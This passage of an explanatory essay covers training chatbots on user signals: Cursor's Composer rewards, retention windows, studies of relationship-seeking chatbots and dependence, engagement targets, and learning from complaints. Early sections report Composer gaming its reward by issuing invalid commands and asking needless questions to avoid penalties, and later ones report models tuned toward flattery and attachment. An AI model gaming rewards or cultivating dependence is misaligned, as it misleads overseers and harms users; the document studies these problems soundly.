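Cursor made user behaviour part of the reward. A Daily Dose of DS course on reinforcement learning dates the company's account of this method to March 2026 and gives two examples of the signals: whether the programmer kept a suggested edit and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. Both reflect the quality of one piece of work more directly than a return visit does, since a programmer may cancel a subscription for an unrelated reason, such as changing jobs.

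Jackson and colleagues report the A/B results for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response (latency) | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error. The first two measures also overlap with what the training rewarded, so they are not an independent check. Speed may also account for part of the change, since people are more patient with a tool that answers quickly. On the companion app Chai, Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%, with no change to the chatbot's replies.

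Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. It issued invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began to count those commands as failures. It also put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which was harder to spot because the questions looked polite. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose points for code it had not written.

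Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit earns +1 if the programmer keeps it and −1 if not, and that a question earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer keeps the edit, editing earns 2p − 1 on average, so asking earns more whenever p is below 50%. Asking would be reasonable if the request were ambiguous, but each question takes the programmer's time, which the reward doesn't account for. If the reward subtracted 0.2 per question, Composer would ask only when p was below 40%.

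Cursor wants Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous. But according to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward function meant the incentive to ask never reversed, which would have made editing rates fall steeply if left alone. They noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it. Thumbs ratings on Meta's AI characters had the opposite fault of undervaluing clarifying questions, which users seldom rewarded even when they were useful.

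Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also less likely to go unnoticed, because real users are trying to get something done. If the reward truly captures what users want, they say, then raising it must produce a better model, and each hack is in effect a bug report. This argument depends entirely on the reward capturing what users want. Programmers notice when an assistant won't write code, but they are much less likely to notice an edit that works today and fails next month on an unusual input, and that edit stays in the codebase like any other.

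### Short and long windows

How much a behavioural measure can reveal depends on how long the developer waits.

| Product | Measure | Usual window |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's Composer | Response to an edit | Under an hour |
| Chai | Conversation length | 12 hours |
| Meta's AI characters | Breadth and depth | 7 days |
| Meta AI | Retention | Days 8–14 |
| Chai | Retention | 30 days |

A short window gives results sooner and makes it easier to connect a reaction to its cause. Composer's developers usually learn how an edit went within an hour, which is one reason they can release a new version every five hours. As coding agents work for longer on their own, the developers expect feedback to come less often but be "crisper", because the user will judge a finished piece of work. But each verdict will then have to cover many steps. Cursor says that a single run of its later model, Composer 2.5,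 can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that it is increasingly difficult to work out which part of a run deserves the credit. A retention label that covers forty chat answers poses the same difficulty.

Chai's experiments from 2023 show what a short window can cost. Retention over thirty days takes thirty days to measure, and every user in the test has to stay with the same chatbot throughout. Irvine and colleagues therefore screened reward models by conversation length first, and normally ran the retention test only on those that beat the previous record. But the reward model that picked replies users were unlikely to regenerate barely lengthened conversations, yet it raised thirty-day retention by 24.7%, twice as much as the one that kept conversations going. Had the researchers applied their usual screen, they would probably have thrown the better of the two away. (The margins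 are about 4.5 points on each retention figure, so the difference between these two is fairly secure, while the further lead of the model that combined both signals may be chance.)

All three of Chai's retention gains also grew over the month, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days. On that pattern, a gain grows about as much between day 10 and day 30 as between day 1 and day 3, so a test that stopped after a few days would have underestimated all three.

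An apparent advantage can also shrink over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the internal activations of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which covers humour, simulated emotion, talk about itself and displays of interest in the user. They randomly assigned each participant one version, and participants rated every conversation on scales from 0 to 100.

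At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the versions that avoided such behaviour. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. Users had slowly come to find the friendlier chatbots less engaging and the others more so. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any stage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on systematically overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. The friendlier chatbots were still ahead after a month, though, so they would also have won a longer test, by a smaller margin.

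### Wanting more and liking it less

A longer window helps if the developer asks people how much they like the chatbot, but it may not help if the developer counts how often they return. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and people can want to repeat an experience they don't like, as in addiction. Kirk and colleagues found signs of this. While the appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbots declined, their users' sadness at the end of conversations grew faster than it did among users of the cooler versions. Those users were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100. Yet they felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and after a month their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had used a cooler version.

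Measured by retention, people's growing wish for more would presumably have counted as success. The experiment can't confirm this, because participants were asked to have a conversation every weekday, so their attendance didn't show how often they would have come back by choice.

By the researchers' classification, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, close to the quarter we would expect if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional matters instead of politics, it was about one more for every 11. These effects are small for an individual but would still matter in a product with hundreds of millions of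 users.

Users found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and grew most attached to them, while the most extreme version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They found that the typical 2025 model was slightly less relationship-seeking than the version that maximised attachment, and that models were moving towards that version. A developer who optimises for either ratings or return visits would probably arrive at about the same level of relationship-seeking.

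Heavy use was also a poor sign of benefit in the other large study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after adjustment for their starting levels. A company that ranked these participants by minutes of use would have put the worst-off users near the top.

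That doesn't mean the extra minutes caused the harm. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topics, but people chose how long to talk, and someone whose month was going badly may have talked more. In one of the randomised comparisons, people who used an emotionally expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text, but were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. This advantage faded among the heaviest users, and the comparison is also hard to interpret because the voice itself changed how long people talked. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether light users were better off than they would have been without one.

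Time spent can overstate or understate how useful a chatbot is. It can be high because someone is lonely, and low because the chatbot solved the problem in two minutes, so a tenant who quickly gets a perfect letter counts as a light user.

### Engagement as a company goal

OpenAI has publicly accepted part of this argument. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also used the post to introduce reminders to take a break during long sessions. It said that it tracks daily, weekly and monthly return visits too, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

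Return visits are the better of the two measures, since a person can finish a task quickly and still come back with another. But "useful enough to come back to" assumes that people return because the product is useful, and HH drew people back at least partly by flattering them. OpenAI could test the assumption by separating users who return with a new task from those who return with the same unresolved problem or no task at all.

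Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how return visits came to matter inside OpenAI. The company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, recalls that the hiring was controversial among researchers who did not see why usage should count. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure. In October 2025, two months after the less flattering GPT-5 came out, Turley declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

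A target for daily users is different from a training reward for them, because the company could meet the target with better answers, a lower price or a new feature. But the target gives managers a reason to prefer whichever candidate model scores higher on return visits, which is how HH was selected.

Advertising would strengthen the incentive to increase how long people use an assistant and how often they return. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives this as a reason for keeping its assistant free of advertisements. It argues that neither measure necessarily goes with being helpful, and that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic is also describing its own business, which runs on subscriptions and corporate contracts. Subscriptions create a milder form of this pressure because customers have to renew them, although someone who uses a tool for ten minutes a week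 can still choose to renew.

OpenAI has taken the other course, describing advertising as a natural extension of ChatGPT for people who are close to a decision. It still presents record numbers of daily and weekly users as evidence of growth. It has promised not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) calls this the hardest of the company's advertising pledges to keep. The pledge is also narrow, because OpenAI could keep it and still choose each new model by how many people come back the next day.

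## Are complaints more useful for training than praise?

A developer learns even less about what to change in an answer from a return visit than from a thumbs-up, but a written complaint can be quite specific. Suppose the tenant does know the law and types, "It's fourteen days here, not thirty." From her message, the developer can see which sentence is wrong and how to correct it.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to her whole letter. A thumbs-up would credit every sentence, including the one with the wrong deadline, and a thumbs-down would count against every sentence without showing what to write instead. Suppose the model writes thirty days in 60% of such letters, twenty-one days in 30% and the correct fourteen days in 10%. If thumbs-down ratings eliminate the thirty-day letters and the other two keep their proportions, 75% of letters will still have the wrong deadline, twenty-one days.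 A thumbs-up on a fourteen-day letter would help directly, but only one letter in ten has that deadline. The written correction works even if the model never writes fourteen days.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the content of a complaint matters. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and planted errors in them, such as a missing step or a reversed cause and effect. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with or without a simulated user's complaint.

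| What the complaint contained | Errors fixed, larger model | Errors fixed, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86% | 49% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What the problem was | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

(The paper's main text gives 43% and 78% for the smaller model with no complaint and with a full correction.) Telling a model only that its answer was wrong gave about a third of the benefit of a full correction. When the error was a reversed cause and effect, this lowered the share of cases the larger model fixed from 85% to 80%. The models were revising answers, not training on them, so the table shows how much information each kind of complaint carries, not how much a model would gain from training.

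### How people complain in conversation

Few users write formal comments, but many react in their next message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, sorts these reactions into five kinds. One of the researchers read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection gathered through Chatbot Arena, and found 101 reactions in 77 of them.

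| Kind of feedback | What the user does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Makes the same request again in other words | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | 24 |
| Correction | Says the answer is wrong and how to put it right | 18 |
| Pointing out an error | Says the answer is wrong and nothing more | 13 |
| Praise | Thanks the model or confirms the answer | 9 |

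Complaints in users' messages outnumbered praise by ten to one, and by about fifteen to one when a language model searched the whole collection. The researchers don't find this surprising, because users can get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it. But nearly 80% of thumbs ratings on Claude conversations were positive, so a developer who reads messages will get a very different impression from one who counts ratings.

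In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled whole conversations by hand, using the same five kinds of feedback. They compared LMSYS with WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in return for free access to ChatGPT models. The user's second message contained feedback in 58% of LMSYS conversations and 88% of WildChat ones. From the fifth message on, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback, but praise was rare throughout.

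Other studies found much less feedback in WildChat. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify its messages. They found that 26.5% retried a request with feedback, 4.8% repeated a request without adding anything and 1.25% were praise. Together, these make up about 45% of messages after the opening one, compared with 92% in the 34 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled. *WildFeedback* (2024) reports clear satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8% of multi-turn WildChat conversations. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study separates complaints from new requests. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, though the user may just have thought of the label later.

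Automatic extraction also adds errors. In the 2024 work on LMSYS, the language model marked 134 passages as feedback in the hand-labelled conversations, but only 58 matched the researcher's labels. However, it did not mistake praise for complaint.

### Training on praise, complaints or both

Since complaints are so much more common, it would be convenient if a model could learn from them alone. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, tested this with a training objective that has a separate term for each:

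α × (average log-probability of accepted answers) − (1 − α) × (average log-probability of rejected answers) − β × (distance from the starting policy).

Setting α to 1 uses only praise, and setting it to 0 uses only complaints. The log-probability of an accepted answer can't rise above zero, but that of a rejected answer can fall without limit, so a policy trained only on complaints can keep improving its score by making bad answers less likely, regardless of what it produces instead. In the experiments, learning from praise alone worked at every β tested, but learning from complaints alone worked only with a large β, which kept the policy close to its starting point.

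A small language model learned fastest when trained on both positive and negative labels. This also led to reward hacking soonest, with the model's results on a separate comparison starting to fall partway through training. The labels came from a reward model, so unlike feedback from real users, they had no gaps and were not affected by mood.

Two other studies found advantages to negative examples. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models trained only on failed attempts generalised better than models trained only on successes, while training on both gave the best fit to the training problems. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during a critical phase of training for multiple-choice tests, wrong answers raised accuracy much more than right ones. But ruling out one option in a multiple-choice question leaves only a few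 others, and the answer key is reliable, whereas a user who rejects a letter written by a chatbot leaves countless possible alternatives and may be mistaken.

Chen and colleagues give the first of these reasons to explain why imitating only praised moves worked best in their shape-picking game. Complaints seemed to disrupt the model's learning. One version, trained on both praise and complaints with KTO, broke down partway through and began producing garbled moves, so the choice of algorithm may also have mattered.

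With ordinary chats, complaints helped slightly. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* trained three models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human evaluator preferred the trained models to the originals in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of comparisons. However, the originals had never been trained to chat, so training on almost any conversations would have helped. The paper checked this for the largest model, using three automated judges.

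| Training data | GPT-4 | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random conversations | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Praised answers | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| Praised answers, then complaints as well | 79% | 74% | 75% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model to the original. Choosing praised answers instead of random ones raised this share by three to six percentage points, and also using complaints raised it by another one to four. A fair answer would require comparing praise alone, complaints alone and both together, using the same algorithm and real users' feedback, and none of these experiments does that.

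### Do the user's words help?

The experiments above treat each complaint only as a negative label. Liu and colleagues tried to use what the complaints said. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, they had GPT-4o-mini write both a fresh answer to the original request and a revision that took the complaint into account. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on each kind of replacement, using 20,000 conversations per training run. Because GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the chatbots in the logs, they also trained on its fresh answers to randomly chosen requests, to see how much learning from a stronger model helped by itself.

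They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat data:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as plus and minus signs | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
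| Fresh answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers, requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Revisions guided by the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on guided revisions gave the best scores on the short questions. On the hard questions, it gave worse scores than training on fresh answers to random requests, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Results with the LMSYS data were similar, except that guided revisions no longer improved Mistral's score on MT-Bench.

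Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows them less closely. This seems plausible given how the training worked. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the model learns to give the revised, vegan recipe in reply to the original request, which didn't mention being vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use this example to explain why they filter out complaints based on personal taste. An AI model classified only 47.9% of the real complaints they collected as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. If the proportion was similar in Liu and colleagues' data, about half of the guided revisions taught the model one person's preference as a general rule.

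### Is the judge at fault?

Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of replacement directly. Even when given the complaint, the model rated the guided revision higher only 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat. When it was given only the original request, the figures fell to 19% and 9%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that feedback does improve answers and that automated judges fail to detect the improvement.

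Their main evidence is that revisions made with feedback fixed more of the problems. The first table shows the gain on planted errors. On 1,000 real complaints, the larger model addressed the user's point 89% of the time when it was given the complaint and 70% when it wasn't. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions of the answers that drew these complaints, it more often preferred the one made without feedback.

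That preference could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the problem and the unaided one read better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and the unaided one had not. The judge chose the fixed revision in 34% of 215 cases when the larger model revised real answers, and in 54% of 274 cases when the smaller model did. For planted errors, the figures were 55% for the larger model and 81% for the smaller.

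They argue that a model is bad at judging solutions to problems it can't solve. When Gemini 3 Flash judged revisions of planted errors, it picked the right one 88% of the time if it could fix the error without help, and 72% if it needed the complaint. Revisions made with feedback also changed more of the content, while unaided revisions more often polished the style, and the judge seemed to favour that polish. If this is right, automated judges are least able to recognise the value of user complaints in the cases where those complaints are most useful.

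The evidence is strong for planted errors, where the right answer is known, but much weaker for real conversations. Revisions in real conversations were checked only for whether they addressed the complaint, and a model that has read the complaint is bound to do better on that, even if the complaint was mistaken. Human annotators also agreed poorly with the automatic check on real errors, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 on planted errors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the judge's choices that were counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct. If the judge picked the better revision in 80% of correctly labelled cases, at least 57% of the 215 cases would have to be mislabelled to produce the overall figure of 34%. With a kappa of 0.24, that can't be ruled out.

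The reply also does not explain part of Liu and colleagues' result. The same GPT-4 judge, with the same instructions, scored both MT-Bench and WildBench, and on MT-Bench it mostly gave higher scores to the models trained on guided revisions. A general bias against feedback should have lowered both scores. Perhaps the judge could identify better answers to the easy questions but not to the hard ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' theory would predict this, but nobody has tested it, and their own experiments did not involve training a model.

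### Learning from the next message

Jin and colleagues trained a Llama model on users' complaints and got better results. The model revised each answer that had drawn a complaint, then was trained to prefer the revision to the original. They also gave it a short summary of each user's tastes, drawn from their earlier chats. An AI judge then compared the model's answers with the original ChatGPT answers from each user's point of view. The untrained model won 32.5% of comparisons, a model trained on fresh rewrites won 46.3%, and one trained on rewrites guided by complaints won 52.0%.

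On two general benchmarks, which were not tied to any particular user, using the complaints improved scores by at most about one point over fresh rewrites. This fits the finding that half of complaints are personal. Much of the information in a complaint is about what that user wants, which is more useful for an assistant that remembers its users than for a model shared by everyone.

Most of the improvement also depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without the filter, the gain on the user-based test shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. They attributed the drop to harmful or inconsistent feedback and poor prompts. But if Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about automated judges, such a filter may also discard good corrections that the reward model scores too low.

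For mathematics, Jin and colleagues simulated users who only pointed to the faulty step, with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the resulting revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. These simulated users were unusually reliable, because human annotators had checked every step to locate the errors. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) compared two styles of simulated feedback on mathematics. The model trained on casual comments like a user's scored 2.5 points lower than one trained on careful reviews, but 5.8 points higher than the original model.

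A method from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, needs no rewriting and no separate judge. The model rereads its own answer with the user's next message in view, and each word (strictly, each token) gets the score

log [P(word, given the conversation and the next message) / P(word, given the conversation alone)].

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. Given the objection, "YES" is still a likely first word, but the words after it are unlikely. If the probability of the next word drops from 50% to 5%, its score is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. Training then makes the extra words less likely without changing "YES", so the complaint no longer counts against the whole answer.

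Qwen3-8B improved on every test after training on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for containing feedback. Two of the tests don't rely on an AI judge. Its score for following checkable instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test rose from 62.5 to 63.3. These gains are small. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced even smaller gains and made the model slightly worse at mathematics and coding. The method learns from whatever the user writes next, so the results don't separate the effect of complaints from that of praise.

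### Complaints that mislead

Some complaints are about correct answers. The tenant who painted her living room black may tell the chatbot it is wrong about the repainting charge because she doesn't want to pay. *WildFeedback* lists "unrealistic expectation" among its signs of dissatisfaction, alongside factual errors and lack of detail. Users of the BlenderBot site also often complained about messages that crowdworkers thought were fine.

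Mistaken complaints become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users wrongly "correct" 2% of accurate answers and rightly correct 20% of inaccurate ones. Per 1,000 answers:

| Accurate answers | Mistaken corrections | Valid corrections | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 14 | 60 | 19% |
| 950 | 19 | 10 | 66% |

The users in the second row are just as sensible, but they have fewer real errors to find. A developer who trained the better model directly on these corrections would mostly teach it mistakes.

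Anger at refusals seems to explain few complaints, at least in these older logs. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5% of answers on LMSYS and under 1% on WildChat, and were no more common among answers that drew complaints. Praise was more worrying for safety. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users congratulated the model on breaking its own rules. Han and colleagues had a similar problem with heart reactions on Meta AI, but left such examples in the training data because filtering barely helped.

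Attackers can abuse either signal, but a written correction gives them more control. A landlord who clicks thumbs-down can only make the model less likely to give the fourteen-day deadline, whereas one who writes "No, it's thirty" also supplies the replacement. Chen and colleagues warn that a malicious user could talk a model into harmful behaviour this way, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell honest from hostile feedback.

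Checking unreliable complaints can still be a good way to find errors. In the second row of the table, someone who checked all 29 corrections would find ten real mistakes. Someone who checked answers at random would have to check about 200 to find that many.

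## How can the skew be corrected, and how do developers weight the feedback?

Feedback can be skewed in several ways, which need different corrections. Developers can use statistical weights to compensate for users who give feedback at different rates, provided they know those rates. Weighting can't correct a thumbs-up on a letter that gives the wrong deadline, so someone has to check the deadline. Where users reward a model for agreeing with them, developers have to change the reward used in training.

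### Giving some clicks more weight than others

Take the earlier assistant whose answers are good 80% of the time, with users rating 1% of the good answers and 4% of the bad ones. Every 1,000 answers draw 8 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down. Inverse-propensity weighting divides each rating by its propensity, the probability that a user would leave it:

8 thumbs-up ÷ 0.01 = 800 good answers

8 thumbs-down ÷ 0.04 = 200 bad answers.

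The estimate is 80%, which is correct. Each thumbs-up stands in for 100 good answers and each thumbs-down for 25 bad ones.

The same division can correct a reward model. In an earlier example, a useful answer had a 0.45% chance of getting a heart and a cheerful farewell had a 0.6% chance. Users who liked the answer clicked the heart 0.5% of the time, while users who liked the farewell clicked it 1% of the time. Dividing by those rates gives the share of users who liked each response, 90% for the answer and 60% for the farewell, so the useful answer scores higher.

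Statisticians developed this weighting for surveys and medical studies. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought it to systems that recommend films, where people mostly rate what they expect to enjoy. An earlier paper, *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012), had addressed the same problem with a single statistical model of both people's ratings and their decisions whether to rate. Weighting is simpler because it treats the two separately.

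Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on film ratings for which they knew every value. They hid about 95% of the ratings in a way that imitated real users, then used the rest to judge two flawed predictors. The first predictor mistook some one-star ratings for five stars, and the second made the same number of mistakes on four-star ratings. The first had a true average error of 0.102 stars, and the second 0.026. Estimates from the visible ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictor look far better, because people rarely rate films they hate and few of its mistakes were visible. The weighted estimates matched the true values.

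They could do this because they had set the probabilities themselves. A chatbot developer has to estimate them, and can't do so from click counts alone. If the developer of our assistant believes that users rate 2% of bad answers when the true figure is 4%, the developer will count the 8 thumbs-down as 400 bad answers and get an estimate of 67%.

Weighting also makes estimates noisier. If 8 thumbs-up are expected, chance could easily produce 5 or 11 instead, and the estimated share of good answers would then be 71% or 85%. The noise is worst for the kinds of answers that users rarely rate, where one click may represent thousands of answers.

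### Correcting topic by topic

Post-stratification is a related method that divides answers into groups, estimates quality within each group, and averages the estimates, weighted by the groups' true sizes. Suppose an assistant writes 80,000 answers about code, of which 90% are good, and 20,000 letters, of which 60% are good. Users rate 0.5% of the code answers and 4% of the letters, regardless of quality. The developer receives 400 ratings on code, 360 of them thumbs-up, and 800 on letters, 480 of them thumbs-up. Only 70% of the ratings are positive, because two thirds of them are for letters. Weighting each group by its share of answers gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, the true share of good answers.

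This correction takes little work because the developer can count answers by topic without judging them. But it relies on users being equally likely to rate good and bad answers within a topic. If tenants who get bad letters rate them more often than tenants who get good ones, the estimate for letters will be wrong even before it is averaged with the estimates for other topics.

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to correct for both problems at once. In their simulation on GPT-4-scored answers, software sorted the prompts into 18 topics. A statistical model then estimated each topic's quality and response rates, using data from the other topics to help with those that had few ratings. One version also had an informed prior on the response rates, which is an assumption about what rates are plausible before the model sees the data. The table gives each method's error in percentage points. The first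 column is the upper limit on how many times more likely simulated users could be to rate a bad answer than a good one.

| Largest ratio | Raw thumbs-up share | Weighting by topic | Model, vague priors | Model, informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

Topic weighting was nearly perfect when response depended only on topic and poor otherwise. At a ratio of 10, the four versions of the model without informed priors were off by 22 to 33 points. More elaborate statistics didn't help until the researchers added outside knowledge about how users respond. The paper's abstract gives the raw error as 25 to 43 points, but its results give 2.5.

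The informed prior was rather accurate. It assumed that users rate about 7% of good answers, the simulation's own average, and about 2.5 times as many bad ones. Published rates for real chatbots are mostly well below 7%, so a developer would need to set a new prior. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating it from the product's dashboard. The developer doubles the share of answers with a thumbs-up to get the response rate on good answers, and divides thumbs-down by thumbs-up to get the ratio that replaces 2.5.

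This shortcut has a serious flaw: it assumes that half of all answers are good, so it implies 50% whatever the counts are. Applied to our assistant, it gives a response rate of 1.6% for good and bad answers alike. If 0.8% of all answers have a thumbs-up and users rate 1.6% of good answers, then half of the answers must be good. The researchers reply that their priors are wide enough to absorb the error if the true share of good answers is between 30% and 70%. Our assistant's share is 80%, and many commercial products may have a similar one.

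In 50 reruns at a ratio of 10, the model's 95% interval always contained the true value, whereas the interval from the simplest version never did. But the model's interval in the main run ran from 38% to 72%, and judging about 30 randomly chosen answers would have produced one just as narrow.

The simulated users also gave a thumbs-down to every bad answer they rated, so the experiment left out subtle errors. Correcting for response rates recovers only the share of answers that look good to users, as with models A and B.

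### Asking people who would have stayed silent

A developer can choose whom to ask instead of modelling who responds. Marlin and colleagues did this in 2006 with users of Yahoo!'s internet radio service, who could rate songs as they listened. They gave each participant ten random songs to rate, then compared these ratings with ones the same people had volunteered. Four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs. In about 1,700 cases, a person had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings mostly agreed, so a change in standards doesn't explain the gap. Part of the gap arose because the service let listeners steer their stations towards music they liked.

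About 94% of the listeners also said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. This is the same J shape found in product reviews, and it suggests that volunteered ratings can underrepresent neutral opinions as well as those at one end of the scale.

A chatbot could do something similar by requesting a rating after one answer in a thousand, chosen at random. Suppose half of the satisfied users and 60% of the dissatisfied ones reply. If 80% of the assistant's answers are good, 77% of the replies would be positive, compared with 50% of the volunteered clicks in the earlier example. The remaining error is small because the two response rates are close.

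Random requests for feedback reach people who would never have clicked, but those people still can't spot a wrong deadline. The developer needs expert reviewers to catch such errors, and has to decide which answers they read. Most of model B's errors were hidden, and all 1,200 of those looked good to users, so none would be among its 16 thumbs-down. About 12 would be among its 96 thumbs-up, and the other 1,188 or so would be among the answers that nobody rated. Reviewing complaints is an efficient way to find errors that users notice, but a developer who reviewed nothing else would miss every hidden error in this example.

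An audit doesn't have to be large. If the experts catch every error, reviewing about 490 random answers from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A's 10% error rate and B's 16%. The retention test in an earlier example needed about 950,000 users in each group, so the audit is still cheaper even though experts are expensive. The developer can also review extra rated answers, as long as the final average weights rated and unrated answers by their true numbers.

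The audit then supplies the response rates needed for weighting. If experts find that 80% of answers are good, and the product gets 8 thumbs-up per 1,000 answers, users must be rating about 1% of the good ones. The developer can apply that rate to later clicks until a new button or a new kind of user changes it. This again assumes the clicks are truthful, so the audit should also record how often experts disagree with them. Recommender researchers combine the two kinds of data similarly. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small unbiased sample to adjust response probabilities estimated from a large biased one, and notes that unbiased ratings are costly and scarce.

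At Meta, Nie and colleagues sample conversations with the company's AI characters from live traffic for annotators to judge, without relying on users to flag them. They remove near-duplicates, take at least 10% of the sample from the first turn of a conversation, and let no single character supply more than 3%. These limits keep heavy users of a few popular characters from dominating the training data. They also make the sample differ from real traffic, so estimating overall quality from it would require correcting for the difference.

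Reviewers disagree too, especially about matters of taste. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies, then trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. Training raised the model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on new pairs where the annotators were unanimous. When the test used one randomly chosen verdict per pair, accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. A developer who pays for only one opinion on each answer could therefore wrongly conclude that a change had no effect.

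Automated checkers can read far more answers than people can. A model with access to tenancy statutes could check every deadline in every letter. But *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* reports that, in tests with planted errors, an automated judge was less reliable on errors it couldn't fix without help. Developers should therefore have experts recheck some of the verdicts, including some that report no error. For errors that only later events reveal, ratings given after the outcome may be better than automated or expert checks.

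### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

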